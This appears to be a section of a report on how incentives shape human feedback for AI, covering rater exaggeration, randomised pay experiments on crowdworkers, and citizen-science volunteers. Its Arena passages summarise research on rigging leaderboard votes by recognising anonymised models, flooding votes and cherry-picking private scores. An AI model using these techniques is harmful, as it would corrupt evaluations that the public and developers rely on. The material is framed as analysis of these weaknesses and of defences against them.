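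Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) block exaggeration more directly in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. Their method counts which option each rater prefers on each question and ignores how strongly they prefer it. They prove that this method is strategyproof, and that drawing one rater at random and following that person's preferences is too. They assume that the developer sees each rater's reported preferences directly, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues have to estimate them from noisy labels. Ignoring the strength of preferences has the same drawback as using the median, because the 60% who slightly like jokes still win.

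### Does one rater among thousands matter?

Most raters, however, have very little power over the result. Exaggerating by two points moved the mean of five scores by 0.4, but it would move the mean of 5,000 scores by 0.0004. A rater may also not know what the others think, how the developer combines the labels, or whose model it is. Conitzer and colleagues accept that such ignorance can weaken the incentive to lie, but they warn that developers often can't guarantee that raters will stay ignorant, just as they can't rely on obscurity to keep a computer secure.

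Exaggeration doesn't take much knowledge, though. A rater who finds models far too timid only needs to suspect that most others want more caution. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) goes further and treats annotators as strategic once they understand how their labels will be combined. A rater's influence also depends on how many others judge the same material. InstructGPT had about 40 contractors, and in a team of that size only one or two people may know a particular language or subject. Even in a large group, many raters who share a cause can shift the result without coordinating, because their false labels all favor the same outcome.

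For an ordinary crowdworker, the objection is still mostly right. The work pays a few cents an item, and workers can't see its effect on the model. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that labellers might misreport to promote narratives they favour, but they document no case of it. The objection is much weaker for a public leaderboard, where anyone can see the scoring rule and the result, and companies have a financial stake in the outcome.

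### Who votes on Arena

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, hides the names of the two models until the visitor votes, and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the votes into scores. Messenger Bot's *Chatbot Arena Explained* (2026) reports the company's own figures of more than 5 million monthly users and about 60 million conversations a month. By April 11, 2026, after three years, the text leaderboard had 5.78 million votes on 339 models. At the current rate, the site hosts that many conversations in less than three days. Many conversations involve only one model, so users can't vote on them, but the votes clearly come from a small part of the activity on the site.

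In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, the software developer Willison (2025) describes the voters as "a large community of model enthusiasts". They get free use of new models, and some presumably also enjoy guessing which model is which. There is less evidence about their motives than about their questions. Arena (2025) released 140,000 conversations sorted by language and topic, but these don't show why people voted as they did.

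Arena's filter classes only 5.5% of prompts as expert-level, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), and about a third as "hard". LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* describes the expert-level prompts as coming from "expert users", but the filter is based on the question's depth and specificity, not on who wrote it. A graduate exam question could therefore qualify even if the student who pasted it in can't judge the answers.

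In March 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its one-model chats into comparisons, and in May it started counting those votes. This adds votes from people who came for an answer and hadn't planned to judge models. Their prompts tend to be longer and harder. Arena also found two new slants in their votes, one towards the model on the left and one towards models from the same company as the earlier replies in the conversation. It now estimates each slant and corrects the scores. Arena can only correct slants it has thought to measure, and a voter's loyalty to a company is harder to detect.

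### Simulated vote manipulation

Hiding the models' names is meant to stop people voting for a favourite. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) shows that someone can still recognise a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy. In simulations based on past votes, roughly a thousand false votes were often enough to change the rankings near the top.

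That number understates the work involved, because the chosen model seldom comes up. In one simulation, lifting a model from fifth place to first took about 3,100 votes but 206,000 conversations. An attacker would need to automate most of this, so obstacles to bots make the attack considerably harder. The researchers told Arena about the problem in August 2024, months before publishing. Arena already had bot protection and limits on how fast people could vote, and it began adding logins and tests to tell humans from bots. At the time, Arena knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking.

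A second study, *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), found that false votes can help a model even in comparisons where it doesn't appear. As in the Borda example, but on a larger scale, votes that push a rival down push every other model up.

Fleisig and colleagues found in November 2026 that these weaknesses remain in any leaderboard that uses the Bradley-Terry formula and lets anyone vote. They used a public set of just over 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. Raising a model two or three places took less than 2% of the votes, and the largest gains, of 15 to 20 places, took up to 10%. They also showed that supporters can raise a model's rank while voting honestly, by asking only the kinds of question it is best at. Checking individual votes for honesty would not catch this, because the slant comes from the choice of questions.

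These simulations probably overstate the danger to well-established models. The public dataset has about 3,600 comparisons per model, while the live leaderboard had about 34,000 in April 2026, so moving a model there would usually take more votes, although new models with few votes are easier to move. The simulated votes also didn't have to get past Arena's filters.

There are now signs of abuse on Arena itself, which since September 2025 has removed votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), Driss, Frick and colleagues, some of them Arena researchers, worked with 10,000 votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users. Mixing these into ordinary votes could make a reward model worse at predicting preferences on expert-level prompts, especially when they made up a large share. Performance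 almost always recovered when the researchers gave less weight to examples that didn't help predict a small, trusted set of labels.

A flag marks voting as suspicious but doesn't show the motive. Someone may run a bot to get free access to models and click at random, which would add noise but no slant. A filter for unusual voting may also remove votes from an honest person with unusual taste. When Arena applied its filters more consistently in January 2026, the rankings barely changed. The votes it can detect therefore seem to have little effect on most models, but this comparison doesn't measure the effect of the votes it misses.

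### Companies that choose which model to enter

Willison notes that investors now judge billions of dollars of spending by Arena scores, which gives companies a stronger reason to influence the ranking than any single voter has. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed 2 million comparisons and found that some companies tested many private versions of a model before publishing the score of one. Meta tested 27 private versions on the site in the run-up to Llama 4's release in April 2025.

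Publishing only the best score inflates it, even if every vote is honest and all the versions are identical. A score based on a limited number of votes depends partly on luck, so the highest of several scores probably belongs to a lucky version. If each score has a standard error of ten points, the best of 27 identical models will score about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues submitted one model to the real site twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models scored between them.

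LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error of these two scores overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. This is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can choose which score to publish benefits from that noise.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points from 10 versions and about 50 points from 20, which are hard to reconcile. LMArena objects that such figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain shrinks as new votes arrive. An 11-point lead means winning about 52% of comparisons, and a 100-point lead about 64%.

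LMArena also argues that private testing helps companies find their best models, which is true if "best" means the models Arena's voters like most. In a statement that Willison reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made clear that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised "to optimize for human preference". Willison also quoted a later interview in which Mark Zuckerberg said that the version Meta released had no such tuning and ranked lower.

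Companies can also learn voters' tastes from Arena's data. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result doesn't directly measure performance on the live site. The objection has some merit, although Singh and colleagues report that ArenaHard results correlate closely with Arena's own.

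Both sides have a commercial interest. Most of the study's researchers worked at Cohere, a company with models on the leaderboard, and LMArena sells tests to the companies it ranks. Singh and colleagues believe only some companies knew private testing was possible. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any company could take part, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in 2025.

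Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of a model that was tested anonymously as "preliminary" until the model collects enough votes after its release. This reduces the effect of lucky pre-release scores, since the company picked its version before the new votes came in. The label doesn't show how many versions the company tried, and Arena has reported hosting more than 300 pre-release tests. Singh and colleagues had asked for every private score to be published, but LMArena said that it publishes results only for publicly available models.

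In June 2026 Arena added a ranking of AI agents that relies less on votes and draws on signs of success or trouble in ordinary use, such as whether people download the finished file, express disapproval or ask the agent to try again. People leave these signals while doing their own work, so fewer of them are likely to be thinking about the ranking.

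## Randomised experiments on how raters are paid

The way crowdworkers are paid can change their answers, even though most of them don't care which model tops a leaderboard. Researchers have measured this effect by assigning pay schemes at random, mostly on Amazon Mechanical Turk and with tasks whose right answers they knew, such as finding typos.

### Three ways to pay for finding planets

Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013), in *Volunteering Versus Work for Pay*, compared three pay schemes on a task from Planet Hunters, a citizen science project whose volunteers look for planets around distant stars. When a planet passes in front of its star, an event called a transit, it blocks a little of the star's light. Workers looked at graphs of a star's brightness over about 35 days and drew a box around any dip that looked like a transit. To a distant observer, the Earth would dim the sun by only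 0.01%, and a star's own flickering can hide a much larger dip.

The Planet Hunters team had added artificial transits to some real graphs, so the correct answers for those graphs were known. Mao and colleagues used 250 of these graphs and another 750 with no known transit, all of which volunteers had already reviewed. They measured *precision*, the share of a worker's boxes that were centred on a transit, and *recall*, the share of transits that the worker boxed. Drawing boxes everywhere raises recall but lowers precision, while marking only the obvious dips does the reverse.

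Workers earned money per mark, per task (one graph) or per minute, and none of the schemes rewarded accuracy. In a pilot, Mao and colleagues set the rates so that anyone who behaved like the average volunteer would earn $4.80 an hour. But workers paid per mark averaged almost $11 an hour, and some made more than $30. For the main round, the researchers cut the rates per mark and per task and recruited 356 new workers. Average earnings were then between $4.80 and $5.58 an hour under all three schemes.

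| Pay scheme | Precision | Recall | Seconds per task | Marks per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per mark (1.97 cents) | 63.5% | 48.5% | 28.0 | 1.90 |
| Per task (3.31 cents) | 66.0% | 45.4% | 21.4 | 1.38 |
| Per minute (8 cents) | 71.3% | 49.7% | 34.7 | 1.35 |
| Volunteers (unpaid) | 65.6% | 51.8% | about 50 | 1.25 |

Workers paid per mark earned almost two cents for every box they drew, right or wrong, so they had a reason to draw one when in doubt. They drew 41% more boxes than workers paid by the minute but found slightly fewer of the transits. They may not have been cheating, as Mao and colleagues suggest that workers paid this way may subconsciously "see" more transits in an ambiguous graph. Whether or not the error is deliberate, it slants the data because it always adds planets.

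The precision scores understate the problem. They must cover only the graphs with artificial transits, because three-quarters of the graphs had none and precision across the whole set would have been far lower. On the graphs with artificial transits, workers paid per mark drew about 0.76 boxes per transit (recall divided by precision), and workers paid by the minute drew about 0.70. That is a difference of only 10%, so most of the extra boxes must have been on graphs with no known transit, where every box was wrong.

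How much workers were paid seems to have mattered less than what they were paid for. The pilot paid 4.53 cents per mark and got 1.96 marks per graph, while the main round paid less than half as much and got 1.90. The two rounds recruited different workers at different times, so this comparison is not randomised.

Pay per task rewards speed. Workers on this scheme spent 21 seconds on a graph, against 35 for those paid by the minute, and completed the most graphs per session. They also missed the most transits, especially on the hardest graphs, where a faint dip is easy to overlook. Their precision held up better than that of workers paid per mark, since they gained nothing by drawing extra boxes. But hurried misses also bias the results in one direction. If each worker is more likely than not to miss a faint transit, a majority vote will usually miss it too.

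Paying by the minute gave the best precision and, among the paid workers, the best recall. At these rates, it cost about 4.6 cents per graph, compared with 3.3 cents when paying by the task. Workers paid by the minute were also inactive for 15% of their session, compared with 10% under the other two schemes.

Mao and colleagues blocked the crudest ways of exploiting each payment scheme. Workers had to spend at least five seconds on a graph, could draw no more than eight boxes on it, and lost the task after three minutes of inactivity. Without these limits, the differences between the schemes would probably have been larger.

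### Volunteers, and workers who stopped early

The volunteers had the highest recall, and their precision was close to that of workers paid per task. On the easiest graphs, they were significantly less precise than workers paid per task or per minute, but on the hardest, they were significantly more precise than workers paid per task or per mark.

The volunteers chose to take part rather than being assigned to, so this doesn't show that unpaid work is more careful. Planet Hunters attracts many people who visit once, along with dedicated amateur astronomers who write their own analysis software, while the paid workers had only a short tutorial. The two groups also had different tutorials and different methods of placing boxes. Registered volunteers answered extra questions about each graph, which may account for part of their 50 seconds.

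When the paid workers finished, Mao and colleagues asked why they had stopped. Very few mentioned reaching a target for money or time. A significant share had stopped because they doubted the quality of their work, and one explained, "I did not want my HIT to be rejected" (a HIT is a task on Mechanical Turk). A worker whose task was rejected lost the pay for it and got a lower approval rate, which many customers used to decide who could take their tasks. Some workers therefore did only a little for an unfamiliar customer, to see whether the work would be approved. Others didn't want to hand in bad data.

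The schemes paid the same for good and bad work, but many workers didn't believe it. Their caution may also have affected who supplied the labels. If people who doubt their answers leave early, more of the data comes from confident people, who are not necessarily more accurate.

### Paying more

Paying more per task mainly gets more tasks done. Mason and Watts (2009) had people at three pay levels put shuffled traffic-camera pictures, taken two seconds apart, back in order, which is hard when traffic is slow. Watts explained in The Penn Gazette's *The “Dark Matter” of Social Interaction* that the amount of work people did rose linearly with pay, but their accuracy did not measurably improve. The article describes the extra money as a bonus for accuracy. Mao and colleagues describe it as a fixed payment for each completed task, which would make the result less surprising, since a careful answer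 would have earned no more than a careless one.

Mason and Watts attribute the result to anchoring, the tendency to judge a value by the first figure one sees. Workers who were paid more also thought the work was worth more, so they felt no better paid than the others. The structure of the pay made more difference than the amount. Workers paid only for completing a whole bundle of tasks worked harder than those paid for each task, and their work cost less.

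According to Mao and colleagues, Rogstadius and colleagues (2011) similarly found that higher pay increased the amount of work people did but not its quality. Their experiment also varied whether the task came from a for-profit or a non-profit organisation.

Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) tested a much wider range of incentives in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, comparing 14 financial, social and mixed schemes on Mechanical Turk. Most made little difference. Workers were most accurate when their pay depended on anticipating other workers' answers. One successful scheme punished workers for disagreeing with their peers. This is evidence that the peer-based payments favoured by theorists can work on real people, at least when there is a right answer to agree on. With 14 schemes, though, there is about an even chance that at least one will look effective by luck, unless the analysis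 corrects for the number of comparisons.

The financial bonuses in that experiment were also tiny. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) point out in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* that the bonuses were only three cents on top of a 30-cent base, perhaps too little to be worth any extra effort.

### Bonuses for measured quality

Ho and colleagues tested larger bonuses. In their first experiment, 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers each proofread an article of 500 to 700 words with 20 inserted typos. Everyone earned a base payment of 50 cents. One group could earn another dollar by finding at least 75% of the typos that other workers found, a second group got the extra dollar regardless of performance, and a third heard nothing about a bonus.

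Workers with a conditional $1 bonus and workers who got the dollar unconditionally both found 1.3 more typos on average than workers with no bonus. The conditional bonus cost less, an average of 97 cents per worker instead of $1.50.

It seems odd that an unconditional dollar improved the work, particularly since Mason and Watts had found no such effect. The explanation appears to be the fear of rejection that Mao and colleagues had noticed. Ho and colleagues told half the workers in each group that they would get their base pay if they found a single typo, and placed the first one within the opening lines. This promise, which removed the threat of rejection, reduced the number of typos found by 1.5 among workers with no bonus and by 1.3 among those with the unconditional dollar, about as much as the bonus had increased it. The promise had no significant effect on workers with the conditional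 bonus, who already had a clear target.

Ho and colleagues express this as a formula for what a worker expects to gain from doing work of quality q:

p × P(base | q) + b × P(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here p is the base payment, b is the bonus, and c(q) is what the effort costs the worker. The two probabilities are the worker's estimates of how likely work of quality q is to earn each payment. Suppose a worker thinks a second reading will raise the chance of approval from 80% to 90%. That reading is worth 5 cents if the base payment is 50 cents, and 15 cents if it is $1.50. If the worker is certain of approval either way, the second reading is worth nothing at any base payment.

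This may explain why earlier studies had found that higher pay didn't improve quality. Ho and colleagues argue that those tasks were either so easy that people did them well for little money, or had instructions that made the required standard clear. Proofreaders who didn't know how many typos they had to find to satisfy the customer had more reason to work harder when a larger payment was at risk.

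Uncertainty also affected how workers responded to a bonus. In a follow-up with 585 workers, some could earn a dollar by finding five typos and others by finding 25% of the typos that other workers found. The article had 20 typos, so these targets were practically the same, but workers with the percentage target found 1.9 more typos on average, perhaps because they didn't know how many there were and aimed high to be safe. A target of 75% worked about as well as 25%. A target of 100% brought no clear improvement, possibly because some workers thought it was impossible and gave up.

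Larger bonuses improved the work up to a point. Among 451 workers offered nothing, 5 cents, 50 cents or a dollar, the 5-cent bonus had little or no effect, and workers found 1.4 more typos per additional dollar. Most of the gain came from making the bonus large enough to notice. This helps to explain why bonuses of 4, 8, 16 and 32 cents on a one-cent base all produced work of similar quality in an experiment by Yin and colleagues. Even the smallest bonus was four times the base payment. The experiment had no group without a bonus, so it couldn't show whether all four sizes had helped or none had.

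### Tasks that reward effort

A bonus can improve work only if extra effort would improve it. Ho and colleagues compared four tasks, each with base pay of 50 cents and a possible $1 bonus.

| Task | Effect of the bonus | Work quality and time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Finding typos | 1.3 more typos found, out of 20 | 0.42 more typos per extra minute |
| Spotting differences between pictures | More correct answers than any other scheme | 0.17 more correct answers per extra minute |
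| Copying out handwriting | No significant effect | No significant relationship |
| Transcribing accented speech | No significant effect | No significant relationship |

Workers without a bonus already transcribed 95.2% of the handwritten words correctly, which left little room for improvement. The speech was harder, with 75.4% of words correct, but bonuses didn't help there either, whether the target was 80%, 85% or 90%. A worker who can't make out a word in a heavy accent may not do better by listening again, even for a bonus.

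The researchers suggest that customers considering a bonus first give the task to a few workers on fixed pay and see whether those who take longer do better. The evidence for this test is suggestive, because it rests on four tasks and a correlation. People who spend longer may be more conscientious or interested, and a bonus might not give the others those qualities. The evidence does agree with Camerer and Hogarth's (1999) review of 74 laboratory papers, which found that paying for performance helps most where effort improves the result, as in memory tests and clerical work.

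Better instructions can improve accuracy more than extra pay. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, randomly assigned 307 image labellers to different instructions and pay. Some had detailed rules, some had incomplete rules, and some had a general standard that they had to interpret themselves. On a road sign, "no faster than 55 miles per hour" would be a rule and "no excessive speed" a standard. In each group, some workers earned only a base payment of £4.50 and others could earn another £3 for accuracy.

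The bonus raised accuracy by 3%, and clear rules raised it by 14% compared with the standard. Workers with both were the most accurate, getting about 87% of the images right, but also the slowest, taking 32% longer per image than workers with the standard and no bonus. Laux and colleagues conclude that clear rules were the cheaper way to raise accuracy. Rules are a less obvious remedy for preference labels, because they can replace the raters' taste with the company's. For example, a rule that the shorter answer wins unless it omits something important would make raters more consistent, but the labels would then reflect the company's preference for short answers.

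### Can payment displace unpaid motivation?

People also work carefully because they enjoy a task, feel responsible for it or take pride in doing it well. Psychologists call this intrinsic motivation, and some argue that payment can weaken it. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) gave college students 50 questions from IQ tests. According to Ho and colleagues, students offered a large enough bonus for correct answers did better than students offered no bonus, while those offered a very small bonus did worse.

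One explanation is that the bonus turned a test of ability into a badly paid job, so the students lost their pride in it and got too little money to make up for the loss. If so, a token payment could worsen ratings from people who give feedback out of goodwill. But Ho and colleagues note that psychologists don't all accept this explanation. The students may instead have inferred from the tiny bonus that the researchers didn't care much about the answers.

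Later reviews suggest that the effect depends on the work. According to Laux and colleagues, even the theory behind displacement predicts it only where intrinsic motivation is crucial to doing the work well, since people do boring jobs mainly for the money. Three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found that financial incentives improve performance on uninteresting work, but their findings on interesting work conflict.

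The crowdwork experiments fit that pattern but don't settle the matter. Bonuses of 3 and 5 cents did little or nothing to improve the work, but they didn't make it noticeably worse. These workers had come for the money, so they may have had little unpaid motivation to lose. The comparison with Planet Hunters can't show displacement either, because Mao and colleagues never offered the volunteers pay. Testing for it would require offering money to some volunteers, chosen at random, and not to the others.

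### What paid and unpaid contributors say they want

*Towards Fair and Equitable Incentives to Motivate Paid and Unpaid Crowd Contributions* (Wallace, Massachi and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent experiment, which asked paid and unpaid contributors to choose between imaginary tasks. The researchers run Drafty, a public spreadsheet of computer science professors that anyone can edit. In spring 2023, they paid 115 people from Prolific $8, $12 or $16 an hour to add missing professors, while ordinary visitors edited the spreadsheet unpaid. Anyone using the site could also take a survey, and the researchers kept 121 responses.

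Each respondent made 20 choices between two tasks that differed in eight ways, including pay, length, difficulty, who was requesting the work and whether it looked interesting or likely to help others. The survey software varied the combinations at random. The researchers used the choices to calculate how much each feature affected people's decisions.

Paid workers gave pay 70% more weight than their impression of the task, meaning whether it seemed interesting, ethical or useful to others. Unpaid contributors gave pay 40% less weight than that impression. Both groups preferred higher pay and shorter, easier tasks. In both groups, people who made no mistakes in their edits cared less about pay and more about the task than those who did.

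The unpaid editors were also more accurate, by a factor of 1.9 for information that was hard to find and 1.5 for information that required expertise. Expertise may explain much of this. On a five-point scale, unpaid editors rated their knowledge of computer science at 3.8, compared with 2.9 for workers paid $8 an hour and 2.4 for those paid $12 or $16. The paid workers also had to add whole new entries, whereas unpaid editors could correct a detail they happened to know.

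The survey has its own selection problem, because its "unpaid" respondents may have been unusually interested in money. Everyone who completed it had a one-in-four chance of a $25 gift card, worth $6.25 on average for about 19 minutes' work. That is almost $20 an hour, more than any task in the survey offered. The weights also depend on the range of options. Pay ranged from nothing to $16 an hour, and would probably have mattered less if every task had paid at least $8. The tasks were also imaginary, so the results show which work people would accept, not how carefully they would do it.

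### From planets and typos to preference labels

A rater paid per comparison of chatbot answers has the same reasons to hurry as a worker paid per graph, so they should rate faster and less thoroughly than a rater paid by the hour, whether or not a correct label exists. Raters paid for each fault they find should report more faults, including some that don't exist, just as workers paid per mark marked planets that weren't there. The size of either effect could be quite different with chatbot answers.

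The findings on bonuses are harder to apply, because bonuses worked when researchers could measure quality and workers could improve it by trying harder. Some rating work meets both conditions, such as checking whether an answer contains a false date or whether code runs. Choosing between two condolence letters may not meet either. A company also cannot solve the problem by paying each rater according to how well the finished model performs, because, as Liu and colleagues point out, developers train it on a mix of data from many human and AI sources.

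Ho and colleagues could safely pay proofreaders for finding typos that others had also found, because whether something is a typo doesn't depend on who is reading. If raters were judging condolence letters, the same rule would reward them for agreeing with the majority. Even without a bonus, raters who fear having their work rejected could distort the labels by trying to guess which letter the customer would like.

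The effect of pay on preference labels remains almost untested. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly varied the amount or method of pay for choosing between AI answers. The closest is Liu and colleagues' gold-question experiment, but every rater in it had the same pay terms. In their companion paper on contracts, they used existing preference data and didn't vary anyone's pay.

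A randomised experiment on pay can detect slant without correct labels. A company could randomly assign raters to be paid per comparison or by the hour, give both groups the same pairs of answers in random order, and count how often each group chose the longer answer or the one on the left. Any consistent difference between the groups would be slant caused by the pay, though the company still wouldn't know which answers were better.

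## Citizen science: who volunteers, who stays and how accurate they are

Pay seems to have led some workers to mark planets that weren't there on the Planet Hunters graphs. Volunteers have no such financial incentive, but their other incentives affect who signs up and who comes back. Citizen science projects have recorded both in detail, mostly on tasks where an expert can check the answers.

### A few people do most of the work

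Sauermann and Franzoni (2015), in *Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications*, examined the seven projects that opened in 2010 on Zooniverse, the largest website for online citizen science. They included Planet Hunters and a project in which people transcribed the logbooks of old ships. Together, the projects drew 100,386 participants in their first 180 days, counting people once for each project they joined. These volunteers gave 129,540 hours, worth about $1.55 million at $12 an hour, which was then the typical wage of an American undergraduate research assistant.

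On average, 73% of a project's participants never returned after their first day, and they supplied only 15% of the classifications. The most active tenth supplied 79%, with a range of 71% to 88% across the seven projects. The average member of that tenth therefore made about 34 times as many classifications as the average member of the rest.

Even regular volunteers visited less often over time. Among people who were active on at least seven days, the average gap between visits grew from about five days at the start to more than eight by the seventh visit. The most active volunteers took about 14% less time per classification than the others, but they usually hadn't been faster on their first day, so the difference probably came from practice. Sauermann and Franzoni measured volume and speed, so their records don't show whether the people who stayed were also more accurate.

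### Why people say they volunteer

Galaxy Zoo asks volunteers to sort galaxies by shape. Its researchers interviewed some of them and drew up a list of twelve motives. *Galaxy Zoo: Motivations of Citizen Scientists* (Raddick, Bracey and colleagues, 2013) analyses 10,992 responses from a much larger group asked about these motives. When asked for their most important reason, 39.8% chose contributing to original scientific research, followed by interest in astronomy (12.4%), seeing galaxies that few people had seen (10.4%) and the beauty of the images (8.9%). Only 2.8% chose fun, and 16 people chose meeting others with similar interests.

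Men made up 82% of the respondents. Among American respondents aged 25 and over, 69% had at least a bachelor's degree, about twice the share among internet users of that age.

The survey probably describes regular volunteers better than the many people who left after one visit. Most respondents came through the project's newsletter, only about 6% of registered volunteers replied, and the reward for replying was early access to the next version of the site. Some people may also have named the motive that sounded best. But the answers suggest that volunteers want different things, since those who came mainly for beauty or fun cared less than the others about contributing to research.

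Galaxy Zoo limited the effect of these differences by showing each person galaxies at random, so volunteers who came for the beautiful ones also had to judge those that looked like smudges, or leave. Visitors to Arena, by contrast, write their own prompts, so their interests also determine what they rate.

### People who do badly tend to leave

Unpaid work can filter people by ability without anyone rejecting them. *Quizz* (Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich, 2014) used Google advertisements to attract people to short quizzes on subjects such as disease symptoms and film directors. Gold questions measured each person's competence, and the researchers relied on the competent people to answer the other questions, which had no known answer. In September 2013, 11,825 people clicked on an advertisement and 4,091 of them answered at least one question.

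Volunteers who knew the subject kept answering, while those who got questions wrong tended to give up early. For comparison, the researchers hired workers on Mechanical Turk at 5 cents a question and on oDesk, a freelance marketplace, at $5 to $15 an hour. Both groups could earn a bonus for a good score. Overall, the paid workers scored barely above chance, and those who did poorly kept going because they were still earning money.

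An example shows how much this filter can raise accuracy. Suppose half of a site's visitors get 90% of questions right, the other half get 60% right, and everyone leaves after their first mistake. The stronger visitors answer 10 questions each on average and the weaker ones 2.5, so 84% of the answers are correct, compared with 75% if everyone answered the same number of questions.

The paid workers' low scores don't show that money made them worse, because the advertisements reached people who already knew something about the subject. Google's system learned which visitors did well and began placing the medical quizzes on health websites such as Mayo Clinic's. A targeted campaign collected 2,866 answers, compared with 279 for an untargeted one with the same budget. The difference in who quit is better evidence about incentives, although the researchers didn't randomly assign people to paid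 or unpaid work.

Rubya, Numainville and Yarosh (2020), in *Comparing Generic and Community-Situated Crowdsourcing for Data Validation*, also found an advantage for volunteers with relevant knowledge. Participants found and checked listings of Alcoholics Anonymous meetings on local websites. Unpaid members of an online recovery community were more accurate than ordinary Mechanical Turk workers, but recruiting them took two months and $6,000 of advertising. That was about $13 per volunteer, compared with about $3 per paid worker, including the platform's fees.

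The filter in Quizz also depended on what people saw after each answer. Showing them the correct answer increased the number of answers by about 15%. Showing them a running count of their correct answers also increased the number of answers, but the total information collected fell slightly, apparently because weaker participants stayed longer too. The count can only go up, so it encourages even people who are mostly wrong.

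A site that collects preferences has no correct answers to show. It could tell people how often they agreed with everyone else, but those with unusual tastes might then conclude that they were bad at the task and leave. The same process that removed less knowledgeable people from a quiz would remove minority opinions from preference labels.

### Prolific volunteers and screened workers

The most active volunteers are not always much more accurate than the rest. In *Project RISE*, Hsu, Huang and colleagues (2020) built a video collection with air-quality campaigners in Pittsburgh to train software to recognise factory smoke. Volunteers looked at pages of 16 short clips and clicked on those with smoke. Four of the 16 were gold questions, and the system discarded the whole page if the volunteer got any of those four wrong.

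In the first year, 60 volunteers had at least one page accepted, and seven of them (12%) supplied 86% of the accepted pages. These seven passed the check on an average of 76% of their pages, compared with 74% for the next 41 volunteers, who together supplied 13% of the data. None of the 12 people who failed most of their checks became prolific, as one would expect from the Quizz results, but with only seven prolific volunteers this could easily be chance.

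Such concentration makes a few people's habits matter a great deal. If s is each volunteer's share of the work, the habits of the whole group average out only as well as those of this many equally active people:

1 / (sum of s² over all volunteers)

The smoke project had the equivalent of about three equal contributors, rather than the 60 it would have had if 60 people had done equal work, because even the top seven differed widely in how much they did. If one of those few tends to mistake steam for smoke, the other 50 or so volunteers do too little to dilute the error.

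Hsu and colleagues also gave 720 of the clips to 14 Mechanical Turk workers and compared the workers' and volunteers' answers with the researchers' own. When the volunteers reported smoke, they were right 98% of the time, but they found only 83% of the smoky clips. For paid workers who had passed a minimum share of their checks, the figures were 94% and 89%. On a score that combines both measures, the volunteers got 0.90 and these workers 0.91. The workers finished in about 12 hours. Both groups had some training, as the workers had to complete a tutorial before starting and most of the volunteers had attended a three-hour workshop.

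The volunteers missed about 67 of 392 smoky clips but reported smoke that wasn't there only about seven times. This is surprising, since many had joined to gather evidence of pollution, and Lukyanenko, Wiggins and Rosser (2019), in *Citizen Science*, warn that people who know a project's objective may exaggerate. The screen layout may explain the imbalance. A clip counted as smoke-free unless someone clicked on it, so a volunteer who overlooked a faint plume answered "no" by default.

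Checking whether volunteers agreed would have caught few of these misses. At least two people reviewed each clip, and they disagreed about only 193 clips in the whole year. The 720 clips were a random sample of 10,625, so at the same rate volunteers would have missed smoke in about a thousand of those. In most of these cases, every reviewer must have missed it.

### Telling volunteers why the work matters

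What a project tells volunteers in advance can also change the work they do. Lyons and Zhang tested this in *Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort* (2019) by randomly dividing 3,300 Zooniverse volunteers into three equal groups. Each group received an email inviting them to classify photographs of Kenyan rangeland by answering six questions, such as whether there were trees or animals. The first group's invitation gave no special reason to help. The second group read that their contributions would advance crowd science and machine-learning algorithms. The third group read that they would save the researchers time and help "replace the hiring of university student research assistants".

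Neither message changed how many people took part (the groups had 61, 72 and 64 participants). But people who had read a message classified fewer photographs each. The group that read no message classified more than twice as many per person as the research-assistant group.

But accuracy was higher among participants who read a message. Those in the machine-learning group answered every question correctly on 49% of photographs and those in the research-assistant group on 45%, compared with 35% for participants without a message. The difference between the research-assistant group and the group without a message could be chance (p = 0.155). Total time didn't change much, so participants who read a message spent longer on each photograph.

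The gain in accuracy didn't necessarily make up for the lost volume. For every 100 photographs that a volunteer in the research-assistant group classified, about 45 were fully correct. In the same time, a volunteer who received no message classified more than 200, with at least 70 fully correct. A project that can combine many people's answers might reasonably prefer the second volunteer.

Lyons and Zhang can't tell whether the messages attracted different people or made the same people more careful. Their questionnaire somewhat supports the first explanation. Participants who received no message reported spending 7 to 10 hours a month on Zooniverse, compared with 3 to 6 in the research-assistant group, though fewer than half of each group completed the questionnaire. If those answers are representative, the more habitual volunteers worked more hastily.

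Casual visitors can do good work. In *Storm Crowds*, Barbosu and Gans (2017) studied a change in how a Zooniverse project let people divide up their contributions. After the change, anonymous visitors completed more contributions, and these were of high quality, while registered volunteers contributed the same amount as before.

### A bias that volunteers shared

Careful and committed people can still all make the same mistake. By November 2007, 85,276 people had cast more than 36 million votes on 893,212 galaxies in Galaxy Zoo, or about 39 usable votes per galaxy. They chose from six buttons, two of which were for spiral galaxies seen from above or below, one for arms that curve like an S and one for arms that curve like a Z. Cosmologists assume that the universe has no preferred direction, so the two kinds should be about equally common.

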